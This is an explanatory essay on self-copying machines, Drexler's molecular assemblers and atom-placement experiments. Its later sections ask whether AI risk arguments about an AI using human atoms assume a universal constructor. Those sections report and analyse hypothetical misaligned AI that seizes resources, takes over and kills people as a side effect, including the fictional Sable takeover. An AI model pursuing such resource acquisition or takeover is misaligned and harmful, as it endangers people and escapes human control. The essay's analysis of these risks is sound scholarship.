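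The ribosome's closure depends on whether one counts kinds of part or weight. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a ribosome consists of 54 kinds of protein and three RNA molecules. Ribosomes can make all of the proteins but none of the RNA. The proteins are about 95% of the kinds of part but only about a third of the weight. The parts need no machine to put them together. The engineer Eric Drexler recounts in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that biologists separated ribosomes into their component molecules, mixed these in test tubes and got working ribosomes again.

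Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, treat the ribosome as a natural proof of principle for manufacturing with atomic precision. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow a program, but it is not evidence that such a machine could have a wide repertoire.

### Whole cells

Enzymes, which are themselves proteins, build the molecules that the ribosome cannot, including RNA, DNA, fats and amino acids. *E. coli* can make all its parts from glucose and a few dissolved salts. Its closure in parts is therefore complete, although its raw materials and energy come from outside.

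Other organisms depend more on their surroundings to reproduce. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. It reproduces only in a rich broth containing many molecules that *E. coli* would make for itself. The T4 virus is far more dependent, supplying almost nothing but the instructions for its copies. It injects its DNA into a bacterium like a spring-loaded syringe, in Drexler's comparison, and the bacterium's machinery then builds the new viruses.

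Cells can make more kinds of products than ribosomes can, but still only a small part of what chemistry allows. No cell makes diamond fibre, for example. Drexler argues that this limit comes from evolution rather than physics. Evolution proceeds by small changes, and a cell cannot shut down while it replaces its basic machinery, so life has stayed with proteins for billions of years.

### From von Neumann's reservoir to Drexler's assembler

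Von Neumann's first constructor floated in a reservoir of ready-made parts, such as girders and muscles, and he never explained where those parts came from. In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested using factories to build smaller factories, until the smallest machines could arrange individual atoms. According to *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003), Drexler combined the two ideas by replacing the parts in the reservoir with atoms. This resolves von Neumann's omission, because nature supplies the atoms, and atoms of the same isotope are identical.

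The machine in *Engines of Creation* looks a lot like von Neumann's. Freitas and Merkle reproduce Drexler's description of a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and sends signals that move the arm and change the molecular tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in groups of atoms and molecules that supply energy. The arm presses each group of atoms against the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds it.

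Drexler expected these assemblers to use almost any reactive molecule that chemists use, and so to bond atoms into nearly any stable pattern. Under the heading "Universal Assemblers", he wrote that they would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. But he wrote in the notes to the same book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His example is a structure that, like a stone arch, collapses unless all its pieces are in place. An assembler may be unable to build it if the design leaves no room for scaffolding. This resembles the stable pattern in the Game of Life whose pieces gliders can build but cannot join. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs only in that section heading, and nowhere in Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

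Drexler supported the wider claim by arguing that cells already contain molecular machines with all the basic functions, that engineers can combine such parts into larger machines, and that chemical reactions can join atoms in many different ways. These points make a good case that some programmable assembler is possible. They are much weaker support for the claim that an assembler could build "almost anything", because they do not show which structures a machine could build by adding a few atoms at a time.

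An assembler could not itself change one element into another. But if it could build a particle accelerator, some nuclear reactions would count as part of its repertoire under Deutsch's definition.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. His September 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, asks in its subtitle how soon nanometre-scale robots will arrive and answers "never".

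Smalley gave two reasons. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and he assumed that a machine would have to hold each one with a separate finger. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. Smalley's article argues that they would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and the machine often could not release it in the right spot. He considered both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

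Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduces the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction and need nothing else to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers in the same way.

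Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. If an assembler contains something like an enzyme, he argued, it needs water, and then it cannot make anything that is unstable in water. He listed silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium as materials that biology cannot produce. If it works without water, it needs a kind of chemistry that nobody knows. (Organisms do make some hard minerals. Diatoms grow shells of glass, and certain bacteria grow crystals of magnetite, an iron oxide. But they do not build with steel or titanium.)

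Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes and no liquid. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum, and avoiding unwanted contact between molecules would prevent most side reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other molecules, another position or another target.

Smalley's best objection, in his last letter, concerns the range of reactions an assembler could carry out. He accepted that pushing molecules together causes reactions, but said that most of the time they will be the wrong ones. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably could be anything but "a very, very short list". Freitas and Merkle note that Smalley's arguments concern building by mechanical force, not self-replication itself, so they would apply equally to an assembler that never copied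 itself.

Neither man persuaded the other, and the exchange did not settle the matter for other scientists. A 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering repeated both of Smalley's objections and said that most scientists thought a mechanical self-replicating nanorobot impossible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such a system. GiveWell's June 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, quotes both reports.

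The review also quotes Philip Moriarty, a physicist who experiments on moving single atoms with microscope tips. His position seems to fit the evidence better than either side's. He thinks Smalley misunderstood important parts of the proposal, and that chemistry driven by mechanical force demonstrably works. But Drexler carefully chose materials that suit the method, and Moriarty sees no reason to think the method extends to "virtually anything".

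### Drexler's later position

In January 2015 Drexler spoke to researchers preparing the review, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also publishes. According to their summary, he said that atomically precise manufacturing involves no "universal assembler" that could make every possible object. By then he used "atomically precise manufacturing" for a narrower proposal than the one in *Engines of Creation*. Factories, desktop-sized or larger, would take in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and machinery fixed inside them would assemble the molecules into products specified by data files. He thought such factories could make everything modern industry makes and more.

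Drexler told GiveWell that he had never claimed assemblers were universal in the strong sense that a Turing machine is, and that critics such as Smalley had attributed this claim to him. In a letter for the anniversary edition of his book, he blamed a misreading of the book for making molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade.

He is right that the 1986 book stated a limit, but the limit is in the notes, while the heading uses "universal" and the text beneath it reads "almost anything". The later claim is also more modest. Even a machine that could make everything modern industry makes, and more, would not necessarily be a universal constructor, and Drexler does not say it would be.

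### What experimenters can do with single atoms

In 1989 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a cold metal surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope maps individual atoms by detecting a tiny current between its tip and the surface. Xenon atoms hardly bond to anything, so the researchers had arranged atoms but not yet built anything from them.

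The most advanced molecular construction so far comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has published with Freitas and Merkle. Its team inverted the usual microscope setup, replacing the tip with the flat silicon chip they build on. Below the chip, tall molecules stand on a second piece of silicon. Each is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The team uses these molecules both to image the chip and to deliver carbon to it.

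Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon on a chip covered in hydrogen as follows:

1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, exposing two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Remove the iodine from a molecule, exposing its carbon pair.
3. Line up the molecule with the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero.
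4. Move the two surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the chip.
5. Pull them apart, so that the bond between germanium and carbon breaks and the carbon stays behind.

Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added further pairs on top of pairs already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same kind of molecule on bare silicon and then redesigned it to remove silicon atoms. The success rates were:

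| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom from bare silicon, with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | 100% |

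The results on bare silicon show that stickiness is a real problem, as the sticky-fingers objection holds, but that designers can also use it. When the team pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon often stayed on the molecule and took a silicon atom with it. By their calculations, the carbon pair's bonds to the germanium and to the silicon are almost equally strong, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, so a small difference in position could decide which bonds broke. They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, at 5.49 electronvolts. The new molecule removed a silicon atom every time. Cowie and colleagues prepared the surface instead, and the carbon was reliably placed on it.

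The team has demonstrated a few other operations. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, which it released in December 2025, describes removing single hydrogen atoms from silicon with no voltage applied. The hydrogen has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reach the molecule from a distance, but the barrier disappears at close enough range. Another group, Landwehr, Navarro and colleagues (2025), "wrote" molecules onto copper by using the electric field of a microscope tip to turn loosely held molecules into firmly bonded ones.

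These experiments refute the claim that mechanical placement is impossible in principle, but not Smalley's point about the short list. The operations in the table deliver one kind of fragment or remove one kind of atom, all on silicon. Drexler predicted that well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer. The removal of silicon is consistent with that so far, although 163 successes cannot rule out an error rate of one in a hundred. Placement is far less reliable than Drexler predicted. The four steps that produce two neighbouring four-atom chains would all succeed about 70% of the time, and a product that took a thousand steps at 97% each would almost never come out right without correction. Blue and colleagues have taken a first step towards correction by picking up silicon atoms that an earlier removal had left loose on the surface.

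The apparatus has almost no closure. Chemists make the molecules in bulk by ordinary methods, each molecule delivers its carbon once, and the team then moves the chip to a fresh molecule. People also build and run the microscope. J. Storrs Hall estimated in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* that even a simple self-copying assembler would need at least ten million atoms. Drexler's design for the arm alone has four million, without its base, gripper or motors. A ten-million-atom assembler made mostly of carbon would weigh less than a thousandth as much as a dried *E. coli* cell. It could be that small partly because its controller would only receive instructions broadcast from outside, and it would work from molecules that somebody else had prepared.

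### Replicators made from larger parts

Engineers and biologists have built several systems that make copies of themselves from larger parts. Nearly all of them depend on someone else to make the parts:

| System | What it does for its copy | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Modular robot, 2005 | Stacks four cubes | All four cubes, including motors and program, and power |
| RepRap "Darwin" 3D printer, 2008 | Prints about half of the parts, not counting nuts and bolts | Motors, electronics, metal rods, plastic, power and assembly |
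| DNA rafts, 2017 | Line up DNA tiles in the right pattern | All the tiles, plus heating and ultraviolet light |
| Clusters of frog cells, 2021 | Sweep loose cells into piles | All the cells, about 60,000 per dish |

Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built the robot from four ten-centimetre cubes that swivel and grip one another with magnets. It picks up new cubes that people put in fixed places and finishes a second robot in about two and a half minutes. In 2025, Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, described bar-shaped robot modules that can link up and add further modules to themselves. One robot grew by adding a bar, which it used as a walking stick to move downhill about two thirds faster, but it did not make any of its parts.

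The DNA rafts make far more copies. A raft holds loose tiles in place on its surface, ultraviolet light joins them to each other, and heat releases the new raft. The researchers got more than seven million copies in 24 cycles, so the number nearly doubled each cycle. The frog-cell clusters, which Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and colleagues made, contain about 3,000 cells each and swim by beating tiny hairs. Piles of at least 50 loose cells can grow hairs too and start sweeping up more cells. This works for only a few generations, and the clusters never make a new cell.

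These systems have almost no closure, since they arrange parts without making any. Their repertoires are also very narrow. Doubrovinski's question about how much of the copying an object does itself applies here too, because the most complicated work, making the cube, the tile or the living cell, happened beforehand.

RepRap is different because it makes some of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath, and in 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for the first working copy. The machine can also print other objects, such as cups, toys and brackets, but only in plastic. Bowyer's team estimated that about 4,500 RepRaps and their descendants existed two and a half years later. The printers could spread this way while making only about half of their own parts because people could buy the rest cheaply and assemble the machines by hand. Without that help, a RepRap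 could print plastic parts but could not build another printer.

### The lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group that included Freitas and von Tiesenhausen designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would run on solar power. The factory, which nobody has built, would land on the Moon, mine and refine the soil, make parts, and assemble them into a copy of itself in about a year.

The group distinguished closure in matter, energy and information. It also pointed out that a factory has to make enough of each part, quickly enough to keep up with the rest of the work, rather than just be able to make one of each. For matter, it cited earlier estimates that manufacturing in space could reach 90–96% closure. The remaining 4–10% would be "vitamin parts", such as microchips and precision bearings, which weigh little but are hard to make. Those estimates concerned factories that make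 other products, so they are weak evidence about a factory that must make all its own equipment.

Even small imports add up if the factory keeps copying itself. If 4% of each 100-tonne copy comes from Earth, each new factory needs four tonnes of imports. Ten doublings of a single factory produce 1,023 new ones, which need about 4,100 tonnes in total, or more than 10,000 tonnes if the imported share is 10%. Growth then depends on how many vitamin parts rockets can deliver, however much moon soil there is.

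### Limits from physics and from engineering

The lunar factory has both kinds of limit. The Moon's soil is rich in oxygen, silicon and several metals but contains very little carbon, hydrogen or nitrogen, and no chemical plant can make up for a missing element. For microchips, the limit is engineering and cost. The soil has plenty of silicon, but a chip plant is large and complicated, and may itself contain more parts than the rest of the factory. Cells show that complete closure in parts is physically possible for at least one kind of machine, although a bacterium's task is easier than a factory's because it needs no pure metals or separate chip plant.

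Heat is a physical limit that engineers can partly work around. At room temperature, the constant jostling of molecules makes a small arm shake. Drexler has suggested starting with a printer made from biological molecules that works in liquid, and using it to build stiffer machines. He told GiveWell that the printer itself would not be stiff enough to place small molecules accurately. The physicist Richard Jones doubts that soft machines could be used to build hard ones in this way, though he admits that he cannot rule it out on specific technical grounds. He also warned that rigid nanomachines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in the cold and in a vacuum. The carbon placements took place in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms just as reliably at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is encouraging but still about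 −196 °C.

The least certain limit is on what the assembler can build. Physics fixes bond strengths, and careful steering cannot always make the stronger of two bonds break first. Designers can choose a different molecule or prepare the surface differently, as the Ottawa team did. But some stable structures may have no workable sequence of placements, and nobody has a general way to tell which ones. Few working reactions are known today, largely because few people have tried to find more, and the experiments do not show how many are possible.

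Industry as a whole scores far better than any single machine on the two measures combined. It makes everything from insulin to accelerators, including all of its own machines, which fits Walker's ranking of technological civilisation above the cell. But industry includes millions of people, who repair equipment, notice mistakes and work out how to make new things. Nothing in the physics in this section rules out machines doing all of that work, but no factory yet runs and copies itself without people.

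## Do AI risk arguments about using our atoms assume a universal constructor?

AI risk arguments about using our atoms mostly do not assume a universal constructor. The best-known claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI with the wrong goals would neither hate people nor love them, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This requires only that the atoms have one other use. Even bacteria, which are far from being universal constructors, use a body's atoms when it decays.

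Other passages in the same literature claim much more about matter, and a few of them sound like descriptions of a universal constructor.

### What the main texts claim

The passage around Yudkowsky's sentence is one of these. It describes an AI with molecular nanotechnology (the kind of machinery Drexler proposed) "or other rapid infrastructure". Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI could "repattern all matter in the solar system" to suit its goals. The claim is about how much matter the AI could reach and rearrange, and it does not imply that any piece of matter could become any object. For example, a builder could rearrange all the matter in an old house by reusing every brick, beam and pipe, without turning any bricks into pipes.

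In the same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that more space, time, matter and free energy make almost any goal easier to achieve. He therefore expected AI systems with very different goals, even a chess-playing robot, to try to acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. His argument explains why an AI might want matter, without assuming any particular manufacturing technology or establishing what the AI could make from which materials.

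The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. He pointed out that people are physical resources as well as possible threats. In one of his examples, an AI turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. In another, an AI that has to evaluate a mathematical hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. He discusses technologies such as molecular factories and self-copying space probes.

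Yudkowsky and Soares make the most detailed claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligent AI to have at least one preference that a little more matter or energy would help to satisfy. In their account, people could die as a side effect if the AI's power plants overheated the planet, its solar panels covered the farmland, or it burned living things as fuel. They mention atoms last and only conditionally, saying that people would die even sooner if the AI had an early use for the carbon or other matter in their bodies.

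A later chapter tells a fictional story about an AI called Sable. By the time Sable makes its most advanced machines, its robots already do much of the work in the economy. The new machines are the size of cells and consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Yudkowsky and Soares call them "general factories" that build "such things from atoms and molecules as the laws of physics permit". This wording is very close to Drexler's 1986 phrase about building almost anything that the laws of nature allow, and the factories are the closest thing to a universal constructor in any of these texts. In a note after the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares call the picture "not real" and say that only the ending, in which humanity loses, is a prediction.

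### Three readings of the claim

These passages support at least three different claims about matter, which need very different machines:

| Reading | Claim about matter | What the machines must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | An AI could use some of the matter, land or energy that people depend on | At least one useful job, such as generating power |
| Middle | A broad but limited set of machines could convert much ordinary matter | Make many products from common elements, including most of their own parts |
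| Strong | Any atoms can become any object | Make everything from anything, changing one element into another where necessary |

Only the strong reading comes near a universal constructor.

### The weak reading needs very little technology

People already harm other species in the way the weak reading describes, using ploughs and bulldozers. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat destroys the frogs' habitat without needing to know how to turn frogs into wheat. An AI that controlled enough land, power stations and machinery could harm people in the same way, without any new kind of manufacturing. The argument depends on the uncertain premises that an AI would gain such control and that it would not care about the people affected.

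On this reading, human bodies hardly matter as raw material. All living people together contain less than 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon. The air holds about 900 billion tonnes, roughly 10,000 times as much, and it can be collected without harming anyone.

Living things as a whole are a larger store of energy, though smaller than some of these texts suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares put the energy from burning all of them at about a week of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives about ten days for the same area of ground, and admits that the figure comes from memory. Both look too high. By the usual estimate, living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which means about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 million joules per kilogram, burning it all would release

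```
1.1 × 10^15 kg  ×  1.8 × 10^7 J/kg   =   2 × 10^22 J
sunlight reaching the Earth per day  =   1.5 × 10^22 J
```

That is between one and three days of sunlight, depending on whether one counts what reaches the top of the atmosphere or the ground.

The post has a good answer to the objection that such a small store of energy is not worth taking. An AI could use both living things and the Sun. If it really is indifferent to life, even a small gain is enough reason to burn living things, provided that burning them yields more energy than collecting them takes. The post adds that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth without using any human atoms.

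So the weak reading gets most of its force from land, sunlight and heat, and very little from the atoms in the famous sentence.

Machines with a very narrow repertoire can change a whole planet. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of cyanobacteria, which began using sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into food about 2.4 billion years ago and released oxygen as waste. The oxygen was probably poisonous to much of the life at the time and may have caused a mass extinction. Nielsen calls this perhaps the first victory on Earth of a "grey goo", the nickname for self-copying machines that consume everything around them. Cyanobacteria cannot build a steel door or a microchip, but they could have this effect because they were so numerous and had so much time.

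### The middle reading needs closure more than universality

An AI runs on computers, which people currently build and supply with power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a hostile AI would have no reason to kill the people who run the power plants while it still needed them. It would first have to get machines that could do their work.

Those machines need closure, which means they would have to make enough chips, motors, power plants and the equipment that makes all of these. They would not have to make everything that physics allows, such as gold or diamond fibre. The hard items are the ones that the NASA group's lunar factory would have imported, such as microchips. A set of machines that made only a few thousand products might be enough, but a machine that could not make chips would be useless for this purpose, however many other things it could make.

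Industry meets this standard only with people working in it. If robots took over all of that work in mines, factories and power stations, the middle reading could come true without any molecular machinery. Sable's robots do some of this work in the book, but no existing robots could do all of it.

Much ordinary matter already contains the elements such machines would need. The Earth's crust is mostly oxygen, silicon, aluminium, iron and a few other metals. Solar panels, glass, wiring and steel frames use mainly these elements, so machines could turn large amounts of rock into more machines by chemistry alone. This would take a lot of energy. A participant in the forum discussion *For FAI* points out that nothing can live by eating ordinary rock, because rock is already in a low-energy state. Sunlight or nuclear fusion would have to supply the energy.

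### Even a universal constructor would not deliver the strong reading

Bostrom's example is an AI that makes paperclips. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram and an adult's body contains about four grams of iron, so by chemistry alone the AI could make about four paperclips from each person. It could get far more iron by mining the planet, which is about a third iron. On the strong reading, it could also turn the rest of the body into paperclips, but that would take nuclear reactions.

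A universal constructor could carry out the nuclear reactions if any machine could, but it would still need the right inputs, because universality does not make matter interchangeable, and somewhere to put the heat. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who come closest to the strong reading, expect growth on Earth to stop when the planet cannot radiate heat away any faster, with the surface at a few hundred degrees. At 300 °C, the Earth would radiate about 25 times as much heat as it does now.

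That severely limits how much matter the AI could change from one element to another. Making silicon from carbon and oxygen gives off so much heat that, even using its whole heat allowance, the AI could convert only about 50 tonnes per second. At that rate, converting a mass equal to that of the atmosphere would take about three million years. The AI could work faster by spreading the matter out in space, where it would have more surface to radiate from, but on the Earth's surface it would have to use most elements as it found them.

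Bostrom's example of computing hardware requires less of the AI. Such hardware is defined by what it does, so it might be made of carbon, silicon or some other material. The AI would need to know how to compute with many kinds of matter, which is a large assumption, but it would not have to turn one element into another.

### Do these scenarios rest on unproven nanotechnology?

Critics have focused on the molecular machines in these scenarios. The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanometre-scale simulations, wrote a detailed critique in 2023. Yudkowsky had written of cell-sized machines he called "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase titotal could not find in the scientific literature. Scientists had, however, tried to learn how to build diamond by mechanical placement. A group led by Freitas and Merkle hoped to have working prototypes by 2023 and commercial molecular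 factories by 2030.

According to titotal, nearly all the group's publications were calculations. One simulated a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond and found that the carbon stayed on the tool four times out of five. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty, worked on diamond surfaces for ten months, got a few blurred images, and then switched to silicon. Titotal concluded that this line of research had largely stopped, though a new technique might revive it.

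The Ottawa team's work on silicon has since shown that mechanical placement of carbon is possible. Titotal's larger point still holds, because the team has made only tiny patterns and nothing close to a machine. The feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing is also still disputed. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether or when anyone could develop it, and Umbrello and Baum write that it may not be feasible.

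A writer with some experience in materials science, who began the *For FAI* discussion in 2013, made a similar complaint, comparing building molecular machines by chemistry to trying to make a chosen Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the same comparison to argue for the opposite conclusion. It likens ordinary chemistry to shaking the bricks, and molecular machinery to placing each one by hand. Both sides agree that ordinary chemistry is not enough, but they disagree about whether anyone, or any AI, could build the machinery.

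### Biology as an existence proof

The usual reply is that self-copying molecular machinery already exists. One participant in the 2013 discussion asks whether life is already an example, and the book's supplement gives the example of algae, which are a few thousandths of a millimetre across, run on sunlight, and can double in number in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares add that trees build themselves largely from carbon in the air. These examples are a good reply to anyone who thinks such machines are impossible in principle.

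The example of life is a weaker reply to anyone who doubts that molecular machines could build a wide range of things. Another participant in *For FAI* agreed that life is molecular machinery but listed its limits. Cells build nearly everything from a few dozen kinds of small molecule. They work in water, use a lot of energy on repair, and put the wrong amino acid into perhaps a tenth of large proteins. On this view, life is a guide to what is possible, but it does not much resemble Drexler's designs.

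The supplement answers, much as Drexler did, that cells are limited by evolution's small steps and not by physics. If a useful structure requires five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only about one organism in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for selection to favour the combination. An engineer can put five parts together at once. Jet aircraft carry far more than any bird, and the supplement expects a similar gap between cells and designed molecular machines.

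The most detailed example is Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and that, filled to only 1,000, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells. Nobody can build one, and the supplement concedes that his exact design might fail.

This is evidence that designed machines could do some jobs much better than cells, but it is little evidence of how many different jobs they could do, which is what universality concerns.

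The supplement does argue that a system can build a wider range of things than ribosomes make directly. Cells use enzymes to produce materials that ribosomes cannot, such as bone and wood. Similarly, an AI might use ribosomes to make tools that place atoms, then use those tools to make better ones. Deutsch's definition allows this kind of indirect building, so we can't tell from a ribosome's own products how much a system that starts from ribosomes could eventually make. But each step has to work, and nobody has shown how far the chain could go.

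In a separate forum exchange, one writer suggested that an AI could take over algae and have their altered descendants build enough computing hardware to run it. The proposal addresses closure, which is the right requirement. Algae already handle the energy, the raw materials and the copying, but they have no way to make computers that could run such an AI. Cells do grow brains, and chemists have made simple molecular computers, but neither is a substitute for a data centre. Existing algae therefore show that the easier parts of the proposal are possible, but the hardest part, building the computers, remains a guess about engineering.

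### How much of the argument depends on nanotechnology?

AI risk arguments about using our atoms depend on a universal constructor less than their critics or defenders often suggest. The materials writer in *For FAI* was convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by ordinary means such as persuasion and planning, and objected to bringing up nanotechnology mainly because it made a good argument sound like science fiction. The supplement likewise says that its guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". In its takeover story, the AI does not start with any general ability to place atoms.

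Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries that deep scientific understanding makes dangerous technologies easier to find, and that advanced AI would give many people such understanding. His argument does not require anyone to use human bodies as raw material, or the AI to have goals of its own.

Most of the case would thus remain if molecular assemblers were shown to be impossible, and it would still be incomplete if they were shown to work. A review of the book in Lawfare calls its central thesis unproven and lists three open questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Better machines would make success more likely, but it would also depend on what people, governments and other AI systems did in the meantime.

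### A general learner is not yet a universal maker

A fully general AI would not necessarily have fully general machines. Part of the reason is the distinction Drexler (2018) drew in his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* between general learning and universal competence. We call a child intelligent because the child can learn, he said, and an expert intelligent because the expert can already solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn would still be competent. Definitions of superintelligence as the ability to outperform any person at any task assume universal competence, which a system does not get merely by being good at learning.

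He also doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything at once. Learning organic chemistry, learning ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots have no obvious common measure of success, so he thought of them as separate tasks, for which developers would build many services.

Even an AI that has gone from being able to learn chip-making to being competent at it can't make chips until it controls a suitable factory and the materials to supply it. An AI may therefore be general in what it can learn without being a universal constructor, which is defined by what it can make.

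The distinction is a limited argument for safety. Drexler expected AI to automate all human tasks eventually, including developing new AI services. Services that can produce any missing competence eventually come close to universal competence. He argues that someone has to show how the system acquires each competence, and the same applies to each machine.

### Where writers slide between readings

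The supplement has the clearest shift from a claim about nearly any machine to a claim about proteins. It first mentions tiny factories that could "build just about any machine out of the available resources", and then says that machines like that "already exist". Its example is algae, whose ribosomes it calls universal, "when it comes to the building blocks of life, at least". The qualification is fair, but it means that the example no longer supports the opening claim. The indirect route through enzymes might restore some of that support, but only as a prediction about future machines, not a description of existing ones.

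The same page asks why flesh cannot be as strong as steel and remarks, "It's all the same atoms, after all, deep down." Taken literally, this is the strong reading, and it is wrong because steel is nearly all iron and flesh contains almost none. But the argument that follows does not depend on it. The supplement compares the weak forces that hold folded proteins together with the strong bonds in diamond, which is made of carbon, an element plentiful in flesh.

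*But why would the AI kill us?* moves in the other direction, from modest claims to bolder ones. It first quotes the sentence about atoms and explains it in terms of energy from living things and sunlight, which is the weak reading. Later it says that an AI would take people apart once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". This is a claim about very advanced manufacturing, somewhere in the range of the middle reading, although it sounds like the strong one. "Trading partner" describes a role without specifying a material, so a machine made mostly of carbon might qualify. The post gives no evidence that anything could do this, though the claim is conditional on the AI having the ability.

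A less obvious assumption is that an AI that wants more matter can use it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one more gram of matter would help an AI at least slightly, but they do not specify what kind of matter. If heat limited the AI's factories, another gram of rock on Earth might not help them. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the AI could send the gram into space or keep it for later. That answer requires the AI to have many possible uses for matter, which is plausible, but it does not require every kind of matter to suit every use.

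Other passages separate the claims. The supplement's page *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* argues only that matter and energy are useful for most goals, even to an AI with no interest in the physical world for its own sake. It could use them to make more computers, cool its processors or launch probes. The page compares this to how people have no inborn love of what lies a hundred metres underground but dig enormous pit mines because they want metal. The comparison also shows why this modest claim is safer, since miners dig where the ore is and leave most other rock alone.

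## Would knowledge alone give an AI such a machine, and how fast could it work?

Deutsch claims that someone with the right knowledge can perform any possible task in practice, to any accuracy short of perfection. This follows from his view that every obstacle except a law of nature is a temporary lack of knowledge or wealth.

He uses "knowledge" to mean information that tends to keep itself in existence once it has a physical form in a suitable environment. A bacterium's genes are an example, because they cause raw materials to become another bacterium with the same genes. The information has to survive testing, criticism and random damage, but nobody has to be aware of it.

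Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations an entity could perform without creating new knowledge. A country with a chip plant and people who can run it is therefore wealthier than a country with an identical plant that nobody understands. He thinks wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge, although mines, factories and other installations have limited what people could do with that knowledge. He expects wealth to be almost entirely knowledge once universal constructors exist, presumably because anyone with one could build any installation they knew how to specify.

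This seems to favour a very capable AI. Deutsch writes that almost every possible transformation could happen through intelligent beings creating the knowledge and choosing to apply it. An AI that created knowledge much faster than people do would also remove obstacles faster, until only the laws of physics limited it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *New theory probes the fundamental limits of technology* (2014), described constructor theory as a way to think about "the terminal state of technology". He saw a direct link between the theory and the question of which systems anyone could ever construct, but thought it too early to judge how much the theory would contribute. His phrase fits Deutsch's claim, which concerns where technology could end up and leaves open how long that would take. The claim also covers only possible tasks, and nobody has proved that a universal constructor is possible.

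### Possible tasks have no deadline

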